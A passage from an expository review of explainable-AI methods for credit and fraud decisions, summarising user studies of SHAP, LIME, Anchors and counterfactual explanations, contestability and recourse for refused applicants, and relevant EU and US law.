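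### Warnings and better displays

Xuan, Small and colleagues suggested combining explanations so that one supplies what another leaves out. In the later interviews, the nine participants saw all three explanations of Alex's score side by side, which together contained the answers to all four questions. But many kept relying on the explanation they liked best and either treated the others as confirmation or ignored them. An ordinary chatbot that answered questions with further explanations didn't reliably correct their misreadings either. One participant still thought the features in a counterfactual were the important ones after reading an explanation that did show importance.

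Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and then shows an explanation that can. In the online test, some participants used this chatbot, some used a version that only explained the limits, and the rest had no chatbot. Those with a chatbot asked it at least five questions about each of two applicants, then took the test without it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last row is for plots of how the score changes with one feature.

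| Type of question | No chatbot | Limits only | Limits and a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, can be answered | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| SHAP, cannot be answered | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| Feature plot, cannot be answered | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

The chatbot users also did better on the SHAP questions that had an answer, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. But they spent about six minutes longer on the study, and more than three quarters of the questions they asked the chatbot couldn't be answered from the explanation, so they had practised for the test. The test came straight afterwards, so we don't know how long the improvement lasts. Even with the full chatbot, participants were wrong on about a third of the SHAP questions that had no answer.

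People who learned only about the limits rated the SHAP explanation as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. The lower rating is arguably more accurate, though a lender might see it as a drawback.

The online test didn't include counterfactual explanations, but Tešić and Hahn tried a simpler remedy for those in their second experiment. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described these correlations, not what causes higher salaries. People who saw counterfactual explanations recommended the changes less strongly if they had read the note, and no more strongly than people who saw only the prediction. The note addressed only the error that the experiment measured, so it might not prevent others, such as B's conclusion that payment history doesn't matter.

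After the prediction test, Jalali and colleagues showed participants explanations of homes that the network had misclassified, together with counterfactual examples. When participants retook the test, correct predictions rose from 15 to 23 out of 44 for SHAP and from 20 to 31 out of 48 for LIME. However, the questions and homes were the same both times, and no group retook the test without seeing the new examples, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

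For rules, *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* suggests wording that makes the meaning of "and" clear, even if the sentence becomes longer. B's anchor could read: "The bank refuses applicants whose income is not high and whose savings are also not high. It may refuse other applicants for other reasons." The second sentence, which isn't part of the review's suggestion, is meant to stop B from treating the rule as a necessary condition. Researchers could test whether it works, using the same method as for the warnings about SHAP.

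## Do people predict or decide better with one kind than with another?

Understanding a SHAP plot may be neither necessary nor sufficient for making better decisions with it. Researchers test which kind of explanation helps more by giving people a task and comparing the results. But they have measured three different outcomes, and an explanation that improves one may not improve another.

A loan officer who reads Applicant A's anchor, "history not good", can predict that the bank's classifier will refuse the next applicant with a poor history. The officer still can't tell from the anchor whether the bank *should* refuse that applicant, because some people with poor payment histories would repay. An officer who predicts the classifier perfectly and always follows it will repeat all its mistakes. The officer may also like the anchor because it is short and clear, whether or not it helps them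 predict or decide.

### Predicting the classifier

The 2018 paper on Anchors compared the method with LIME in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students looked at ten of a classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for ten other cases. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. Each student used anchors for one dataset and LIME for the other. Ribeiro and colleagues told them to make a prediction only if they were very confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know".

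The table shows the percentage of the students' predictions that were correct, followed by the percentage of cases for which they made a prediction.

| Explanations seen | Adult (income) | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 / 79.6 | 83.1 / 63.5 |
| One from LIME | 68.3 / 89.2 | 98.1 / 55.4 |
| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 | 97.8 / 24.6 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 / 78.5 | 72.9 / 63.1 |
| Two anchors | 87.4 / 62.3 | 95.8 / 45.4 |

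The students also predicted how a model would answer questions about two photographs. After one explanation, 93.0% of their predictions for one photograph and 98.9% for the other were correct with anchors, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME. The students also predicted faster with anchors. For the income data, a prediction took 13 seconds after one anchor and 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation.

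People who used anchors were usually right when they answered, but they answered less often. For the income data, we can multiply the percentage of cases students answered by the percentage of those answers that were right. By this calculation, students with one LIME explanation were right on roughly 61% of all cases and wrong on 28%, while students with one anchor were right on 43% and never wrong. Anchors are better here if a wrong prediction does more harm than an "I don't know". But after two explanations, both groups were wrong on 8% of cases, and the LIME group was right on 71%, compared with 54% for the anchor group.

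Each figure presumably comes from only about 13 students, since each student used one method per dataset. Such a small sample may be why the LIME group's precision on the recidivism data fell from 98.1% to 72.9% after a second explanation, which is hard to explain otherwise. The study didn't include SHAP or counterfactual explanations.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, raised two objections to this design. Letting students answer "I don't know" favours explanations that apply to few cases. Students could also do well without understanding the model, because they could often guess the true answer, which an accurate model usually gives. Hase and Bansal therefore made their participants predict the model's output for every case, and chose the cases so that the model was wrong on half of them.

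One study tested 32 students, who gave 2,166 responses. In the first test, students studied 16 of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and predicted again. In the second test, they saw a case and the model's output for it, and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one.

One of the five methods, a kind of counterfactual explanation, searched for a few changes to the input that would change the prediction, then showed them one at a time. Another compared the case with a typical example of its class, and the last combined the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

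| Method | Income data | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 (± 8.8) | +1.0 (± 9.6) |
| Anchors | +5.0 (± 8.6) | +1.7 (± 9.4) |
| Counterfactual steps | +5.3 (± 10.1) | −1.9 (± 13.3) |
| Typical example | +1.7 (± 10.1) | +3.7 (± 9.7) |
| All four combined | +0.3 (± 10.3) | +3.8 (± 11.1) |

Only LIME on the income data had a statistically significant effect, with a p-value of 0.014. Even this could be chance, because a strict correction for the ten comparisons in the table would require a p-value below 0.005. Anchors and counterfactual steps had almost the same effect on the income data, but the margins of error are so wide that either could be considerably better than the other.

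One of the film reviews shows how an anchor can fail in the second test. The model had judged a review of "a bittersweet film" to be positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". In the altered version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed. The anchor no longer applied, so it didn't help the students predict that the model would now judge the review negative. Anchors describe when a decision stays the same, so they are poorly suited to a test that changes the words in the anchor.

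Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023), in *MaNtLE*, used a similar procedure with 23 people from a crowdwork site and a classifier trained on the income data. They compared Anchors and LIME with their own method, in which a language model writes a sentence about how the classifier behaves on a group of cases.

| Method | Predictions improved | Predictions got worse |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15% | 38% |
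| Anchors | 19% | 31% |
| MaNtLE | 46% | 19% |

Both older methods made people's predictions worse more often than better, but the difference between them is small for a study of 23 people. MaNtLE's advantage may also come partly from a change made after a pilot, in which people struggled with words such as "seldom" in its sentences. The researchers replaced these words with confidence values before the main study.

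### Counterfactuals and plain reasons

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested whether counterfactuals help people learn a system's rule. The 127 participants predicted whether an app would judge a person to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach.

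In a training phase, participants made 40 predictions and learned the right answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another read a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group read only that John was over the limit. All three groups then made 40 more predictions without feedback.

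Over both phases, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% in the control group. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, but averaged fewer than two extra correct answers out of 40. The causal group didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

A counterfactual gives the reader an extra fact, the app's decision for someone who drank 3 units of alcohol. The causal explanation doesn't, so part of the counterfactual's small advantage may come from seeing more of the app's decisions. The causal explanations also weren't anchors, although they look similar, because drinking 4 units doesn't guarantee that a person is over the limit, and participants weren't told how often the reason held.

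Participants in all groups predicted better when the question drew attention to gender or a full stomach than when it concerned weight or drinking time. They also improved on these two features between the phases, but not on units, weight or time. Gender and stomach have only two values each, but the cases contained 60 different drinking times. People may therefore learn more from a counterfactual like "good payment history" than from one like "an income of £45,000". Warren and colleagues note that current methods for generating counterfactuals don't account for this.

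### Deciding on loans with SHAP, Anchors or DiCE

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared all three families of explanation on the same decisions. They recruited 288 people online, most of whom had little or no experience of loan approval, and asked them to accept or reject real loan applications with 11 features each. Participants received advice from a random forest that classified about 83% of its test cases correctly.

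The researchers divided participants among six conditions. One group saw only the application. Another also saw the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its 83% accuracy. The other four groups saw all of this plus one of the following:

- a chart of SHAP values
- an anchor, with its precision and coverage
- three counterfactuals from DiCE
- the three most similar past applications, with the model's prediction for each

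Participants practised on eight applications and learned the right answer after each. They then decided on eight more without feedback, for a bonus of 12 pence per correct decision. The model was right about only five of the second eight, because Cau and Spano included many of its mistakes to see whether people would follow them.

They had expected SHAP to lead to the most accurate decisions. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they required a p-value below 0.01.

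| Explanation | Effect on accuracy (log odds) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | +0.34 | 0.035 |
| DiCE counterfactuals | +0.39 | 0.015 |

Neither the SHAP effect nor the counterfactual effect met the threshold, and the effects of anchors and similar applications did not come close. For a person who would otherwise be right half the time, the first two effects would raise accuracy to about 58% and 60%. The SHAP and counterfactual estimates differ by 0.05, and each has a standard error of 0.16, so the study gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

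The groups were also too small to reveal modest differences. With about 48 people per condition and eight decisions each, a comparison of two explanations has a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, but not five. Detecting a five-point difference would take around 200 people per condition, even if each person's eight decisions were independent.

Cau and Spano also ran exploratory analyses. When they took into account whether the model was right, counterfactuals had an effect of +0.87 on people's accuracy (p = 0.0015), and the interaction between counterfactuals and a correct prediction was −0.84 (p = 0.013). If the regression was coded in the usual way, the effect of counterfactuals was +0.87 on applications that the model got wrong and only +0.03 (0.87 − 0.84) on those it got right. So counterfactuals may have helped people reject bad advice, without making them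 noticeably better at accepting good advice.

This would be a valuable benefit, but the evidence for it comes from only three loan applications, the ones the model got wrong. Every participant saw the same three, and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between applications. If DiCE happened to produce an especially revealing counterfactual for one of the three, the result might not hold for other loans.

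The paper's abstract claims more than these results show. It presents counterfactuals as improving overall accuracy, whereas SHAP "did not enhance accuracy compared to other conditions", but in the planned analysis both missed the same threshold by similar margins. The abstract also emphasises that counterfactuals increased reliance on the model when it was right. The analysis behind this claim found that they increased reliance on right predictions relative to wrong ones, which would also happen if people only followed fewer wrong predictions.

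The model's stated confidence influenced people much more than any explanation did. People were far more likely to follow a high-confidence prediction (a log-odds effect of 1.22), and this probably made their decisions worse. Of the four high-confidence predictions in the main session, two were wrong, and between 73% and 85% of participants followed them. Three of the four low-confidence predictions were right, but people often rejected these. On average, participants decided about 52% of the applications correctly, which is less than if they had always followed the model and only slightly more than if they had guessed at random.

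### Checking a model's alerts

Other studies have tested SHAP, alone or alongside similar methods, on people who know more about the task or about machine learning. They test whether an explanation helps someone who already has the model's score.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP values help people check a classifier's alerts, as fraud analysts do. In their first experiment, 102 students judged whether a model had correctly classified ten people as high earners, first without SHAP values and then, for the same ten people, with them. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. A further test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction, which is stronger evidence that SHAP made little difference than failing to find one would be.

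A second experiment with 57 people, mostly graduate students, used 13 features instead of five to predict who would pass a mathematics course. SHAP again made no significant difference, but this result is much less informative because the confidence interval is wide. For a person who would otherwise be right half the time, it corresponds to an accuracy with SHAP of 33% to 72%.

SHAP did change how people reasoned. For one student with a large SHAP value for absences, 11 of the 29 people who saw the value mentioned absences in their reasons, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. In the first experiment, groups of participants described trusting the model less when a SHAP value seemed counterintuitive, such as a capital gain that counted against a high income. Explanations are supposed to help people catch mistakes this way, but SHAP didn't lead to more correct answers, perhaps because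 its values can look sensible when a prediction is wrong and odd when it is right.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts, and none did significantly better than the model's score alone. The analysts reviewed online purchases that a retailer's model was unsure about. They were right about 62.0% of purchases when they saw only the purchase details, 51.0% when they also saw the model's score, and 59.7% when they saw the score and SHAP values. They were right about 58.6% with LIME and 56.5% with TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for trees.

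Half of the purchases in this trial were fraudulent, although fraud is much rarer in practice. The analysts caught at most 36% of the frauds in any condition, possibly because they expected few. Every error also counted equally, whatever the value of the purchase.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the trial with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, as in the retailer's own data, and analysts could pass a difficult case to a senior colleague. The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. A missed fraud cost three times the value of the purchase, while a blocked legitimate purchase cost 0.8 times its value, including the risk of losing the customer.

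The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each condition.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
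| The same, with SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| The same, with random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| The same, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

Seeing the score made the analysts much faster, but adding SHAP explanations cut that gain by more than half. Lost revenue did not differ significantly between the score alone and the score with any of the real explanations. Results with the fake explanations were about as good as with the real ones.

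Accuracy is a poor measure here. An analyst who approved every purchase would catch no fraud but would still be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but also the largest loss of revenue.

The analysts worked through the conditions in order, with SHAP the first of the explanations and the fake ones last. They may have become better at ignoring explanations as they went, which could partly account for why they were slower with SHAP. With only three analysts, we can't tell how others would respond. Neither fraud trial included anchors or counterfactuals, so we have no comparison like Cau and Spano's among professionals.

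Studies that seem to show a benefit from explanations often don't test people with the model's predictions alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of five anaesthetists who judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model and SHAP explanations than without either. Nobody tested them with the predictions alone, so the benefit may have come entirely from the predictions.

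### Which explanations people like

Among the 26 students in the Anchors study, 21 preferred anchors to LIME. Many said applying a rule was easier than adding up weights. Two students expected to be more precise with LIME, but both were more precise with anchors.

Hase and Bansal's students tended the other way when they rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. For the income data, LIME averaged 5.4, Anchors 5.0 and counterfactual steps 4.6, although the margins of error overlap. The difference between the studies may come from their questions, because a rule can be easy to apply without seeming to explain much. In a survey of 25 people for *MaNtLE*, participants found anchors informative but disliked how few cases they covered.

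People's opinions of counterfactuals seem to depend on how they are presented. Warren and colleagues' counterfactuals were single sentences that changed one feature. Participants found them more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations, but not significantly more so than a bare statement of the result. Cau and Spano's counterfactuals were three altered applications in a table with 11 features, and participants rated them significantly harder to understand than SHAP charts. They were also the least popular format in that study, though they may have helped participants reject bad advice.

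People's ratings of an explanation are a poor substitute for testing how well it helps them predict. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict the classifier's output for the altered case correctly. For the income data, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points.

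The fraud analysts' confidence was no better a guide to how well they decided. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME, the condition in which they lost the most revenue. When given fake explanations, they noticed that something was wrong and rated the information they had received as much worse, even though it still included the purchase details and the score. Yet they did not pass more cases to a senior colleague, and their decisions were about as good as before.

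## Can the person affected use an explanation to change or contest a decision?

The students and fraud analysts in these studies were judging other people's cases. A refused loan applicant wants the loan, and can either improve their circumstances and apply again or try to show that the bank was wrong to refuse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes these options by what the applicant believes. Someone who takes the first option, called recourse, accepts that they probably wouldn't have repaid the loan as things stood, while someone who contests the refusal thinks they would have.

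*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that the two aims also call for different information. For recourse, applicants need to know about features they can change, such as savings. But the best grounds for a complaint mostly come from features they can't change, such as race, gender and age. A counterfactual search for useful advice should hold race and sex fixed, but then it can't reveal that either affected the decision.

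### From an altered file to a real application

A counterfactual explanation describes changes to an applicant's file, but applicants can only change their circumstances, and the file may not change to match. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines what must be true for applicants to change a decision by acting on such an explanation.

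A counterfactual is useful to an applicant only if they can act on the change it describes without affecting other features. "Earn $5,000 more" could mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or finding a new job. If the lender also considers time in the current job, someone who changes jobs to earn $5,000 more loses that time, and the lender may refuse again. Someone who waits for a raise gains time in the job, so a smaller raise may be enough. The $5,000 figure may therefore be wrong for both, and if the counterfactual mentions only income, they may not know that time in the job counts.

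The advice also depends on how the lender scales the features. One lender might treat a year in the job as equal to $5,000 of income and another might treat it as equal to $10,000, so they could give the same person different advice. To find out how hard each change would be for an applicant, a lender would have to ask about their health, family and plans, which Barocas and colleagues consider a serious threat to privacy.

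Loans also come with different interest rates. An applicant who follows a counterfactual may get an expensive loan without knowing that a different change would have led to a cheaper one. The lender chooses which loan the counterfactual is for, and could choose the most profitable one.

### When the model changes

An applicant can take years to follow the advice, and lenders routinely retrain their models. The economy may have changed, or so many borrowers may have followed the lender's earlier advice that the old patterns no longer hold. Wachter and colleagues therefore argued that a counterfactual should count as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model is different by then.

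Advice that would change one model's decision may not change another's. In a small experiment in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used a boosted-tree model to generate a varied set of counterfactuals for a typical person in the German Credit data. Fewer than half of them also changed the decision of a logistic regression, although both models had made the same decision about the person's original file. Retraining the same kind of model on newer data may do less damage, because it is a smaller change than replacing trees with a logistic regression.

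A lender can make its advice more likely to hold after retraining by asking for more than the present model requires. Suppose an applicant earns £38,000 and the cutoff is £40,000, so the nearest counterfactual is a rise of £2,000. If retraining could move the cutoff up or down by as much as £1,500, the applicant would need £41,500 to be safe. The recommended rise is then £3,500, or 75% more, and the extra effort is wasted if the cutoff stays the same or falls. A promise to approve the applicant at £40,000 would avoid this extra effort, but the lender might then have to lend to someone its new model rates as a bad risk.

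An applicant can also follow the advice and get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it. For example, they could borrow money from a relative to show high savings on the day they apply. Barocas and colleagues treat such gaming as another case where a change in a feature doesn't correspond to the action the lender had in mind.

### What Applicant A could do with each explanation

A can get approved by following the counterfactual, "good history and high income", as long as the model stays the same and A can make both changes. A's Shapley values don't give a target for any feature or show how many features have to change. A could improve payment history, the feature with the largest value, and still be refused.

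A's anchor, "history not good", can at least save A some effort, because no increase in income or savings will help while A's history is poor. But it doesn't show that A needs more than a good history, so A might find that out only from a second refusal.

### Showing that the refusal was wrong

To contest a refusal, the applicant first needs a standard by which it could be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues use the bank's own standards. A refusal is *normatively contestable* if the applicant would have repaid the loan. It is *epistemically contestable* if the applicant's true features make repayment likely enough to meet the bank's threshold. If the bank lends to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and 85% of people with the applicant's features repay, then the refusal is a mistake by the epistemic standard, even if this applicant would have defaulted.

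An explanation that conflicts with common sense can suggest that the model made a mistake without showing that the applicant was wrongly refused. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in the German Credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 Deutschmarks, but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for 38 marks more shouldn't turn a refusal into an approval, so the tree is probably wrong about one of the two amounts. It could be wrong to approve the larger loan, in which case the refusal was right.

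Suppose a single feature runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true chance of repayment, and the bank's threshold is 0.5. A faulty model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 is refused and learns that someone at 0.26 would get a loan. The two are similar enough that they should get the same decision, but the bank should refuse both, so the comparison doesn't show that the applicant's refusal was wrong.

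LIME and Anchors have the same limitation. LIME may show that a higher income lowers the score when it should raise it, but an inaccurate score can still be on the right side of the threshold. An anchor may conflict with a rule the applicant believes in, such as "people with large savings should get loans", but the wrong decisions may concern other people to whom both rules apply. If the applicant's rule is correct and applies to them, the refusal was wrong, but they don't need an anchor to show it. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss Shapley values only in a footnote, where they argue that even the version with counterfactuals as background data depends too much on predictions far from the applicant to reveal nearby errors reliably.

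The decision tree in the example was a poor model. It classified about 68% of test cases correctly, while predicting "good credit" for everyone would have been correct for about 70%. Such glaring conflicts are probably rarer in models that banks use, but the logical argument doesn't depend on the tree.

How much this matters depends on what the applicant has to prove. Huang and Grote distinguish between enough evidence to start a review and enough to overturn a decision, and they require only the first. By that standard, the applicant who asked for 1,344 marks has a good case for human review, because the bank must either approve the smaller loan or admit that its model would wrongly approve the larger one.

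Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. Huang and Grote argue that a rejected job applicant can have sufficient grounds for a complaint if they would have got an interview had they been white, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision. But the right counterfactual can be hard to find. A model might reject a black woman, and also reject a white woman and a black man with the same qualifications, yet accept a white man. Changing only the woman's race or only her gender would not reveal the discrimination. With five protected features that have two values each, there are 31 combinations to test. Changing race alone also won't expose a model that uses postcodes as a substitute for race.

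### Better evidence than an explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random seed, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. At least 30 of the models are wrong, whichever decision is right, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. This is a good reason for a review, but it doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake, because the 30 models that approved may be the ones that are wrong.

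The applicant may also be able to prove that the file contains an error. If B's savings are in fact high, the model will approve the corrected file, and a bank that trusts its model then has no reason to uphold the refusal. A's refusal is harder to overturn. Even if A's poor payment history belongs to someone else with the same name, the bank would still refuse the corrected file, because A's low income and low savings are enough for a refusal. Counterfactual explanations are useful because they show which entries are worth checking.

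The third kind of evidence is information that the model did not use. For example, a student accused of cheating can show early drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with more information makes no more mistakes on average than an ideal model with less. But a bank usually has no model that can process whatever information a loan applicant brings, so the two sides have to negotiate.

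Freiesleben and colleagues and Huang and Grote want applicants themselves to be able to test a limited number of altered files. An applicant could then look for errors or discrimination without relying on the bank to choose the right counterfactual. Barocas and colleagues warn that enough of these tests would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret. Eight tests would be enough to reveal the loan classifier.

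### Who chooses the explanation

A bank that expects an applicant to contest its decision has little reason to provide the explanation that would most help the applicant. Bordt and colleagues call such settings *adversarial*, and argue that explanations of individual decisions are unsuitable for them because the bank has so many legitimate choices of model, explanation method, settings and background data. For one common type of model, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data. An applicant can't object that the bank gave the wrong one, because no single one is correct.

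They also argue that an outside examiner who can query the classifier should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing those for men and women. This is good advice for a regulator, but a single applicant can rarely query the classifier.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines a counterfactual as *cherry-picked* if it isn't the best one by the criterion that the provider actually uses to rank counterfactuals. In the paper's example, a lender prefers explanations that change as few features as possible. A woman is refused a loan that she would have got if she had been a man, which is a single change. The lender instead tells her that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work. The explanation is true, and she gets the loan two years later,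 but she never learns that her gender affected the decision.

An auditor will often miss that a provider is avoiding certain counterfactuals. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that claimed only to minimise the number of changes, but also avoided any counterfactual involving sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the provider's full code, but the first ten explanations all fitted the claim, and only 8 of the first 100 made more changes than necessary.

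Detection is harder still if the auditor doesn't know the random seeds. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one run that avoided sensitive features and one that didn't. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided them changed fewer features on average, because the search method is so variable. They recommend that providers commit to a standard, reproducible procedure instead of relying on auditors to detect cherry-picking afterwards. But reproducing an explanation doesn't prove that the provider didn't try other procedures first and discard the results.

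### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 22 generally gives them a right to contest decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that it does.

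In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement.

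The Court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but a single counterfactual may not be enough. B's counterfactual, "high savings", includes neither income nor payment history, so B couldn't learn from it which data the bank used.

A separate part of Article 15 gives people access to their data so they can check it for errors. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must submit that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

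Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human took part. The right applies to decisions that are based on certain high-risk systems and significantly affect a person in a way they consider harmful. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).

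The right in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, even though the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to systems of this kind from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 didn't change. The right's practical effect is less certain, because the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender might argue that it has no high-risk system until those rules apply.

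### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US credit law requires something closer to feature attribution. As Barocas and colleagues described the rules in 2019, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the specific reasons, in practice no more than four. Examples include "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". These must be the actual principal reasons, but the law doesn't define exactly what makes a reason principal.

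An official interpretation from 1985 suggests two ways to find the reasons for a refusal based on a scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, and then name the factors with the largest shortfalls. The following figures are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
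|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 70 | 65 |
| Income | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| Savings | 20 | 25 | 40 |

Compared with the average for all applicants, this applicant falls short by 40 points on payment history, 20 on income and 5 on savings, so the main reasons are payment history and income. Compared with the average for those who just passed, the shortfalls are 35, 5 and 20, so the main reasons are payment history and savings. Because a scorecard only adds up points, these shortfalls are exactly the marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed, and choosing between the two averages means choosing the background data. Barocas and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether lenders use either method.

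Such a notice can reveal a serious weakness that a counterfactual would leave out because the weakness is hard to change. But the notice is a poor guide to getting the loan, because lenders don't have to state how far a factor would need to change, or even in which direction. For example, they can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. A notice to B would presumably list income and savings, but B couldn't tell from it that improving either one would be enough.
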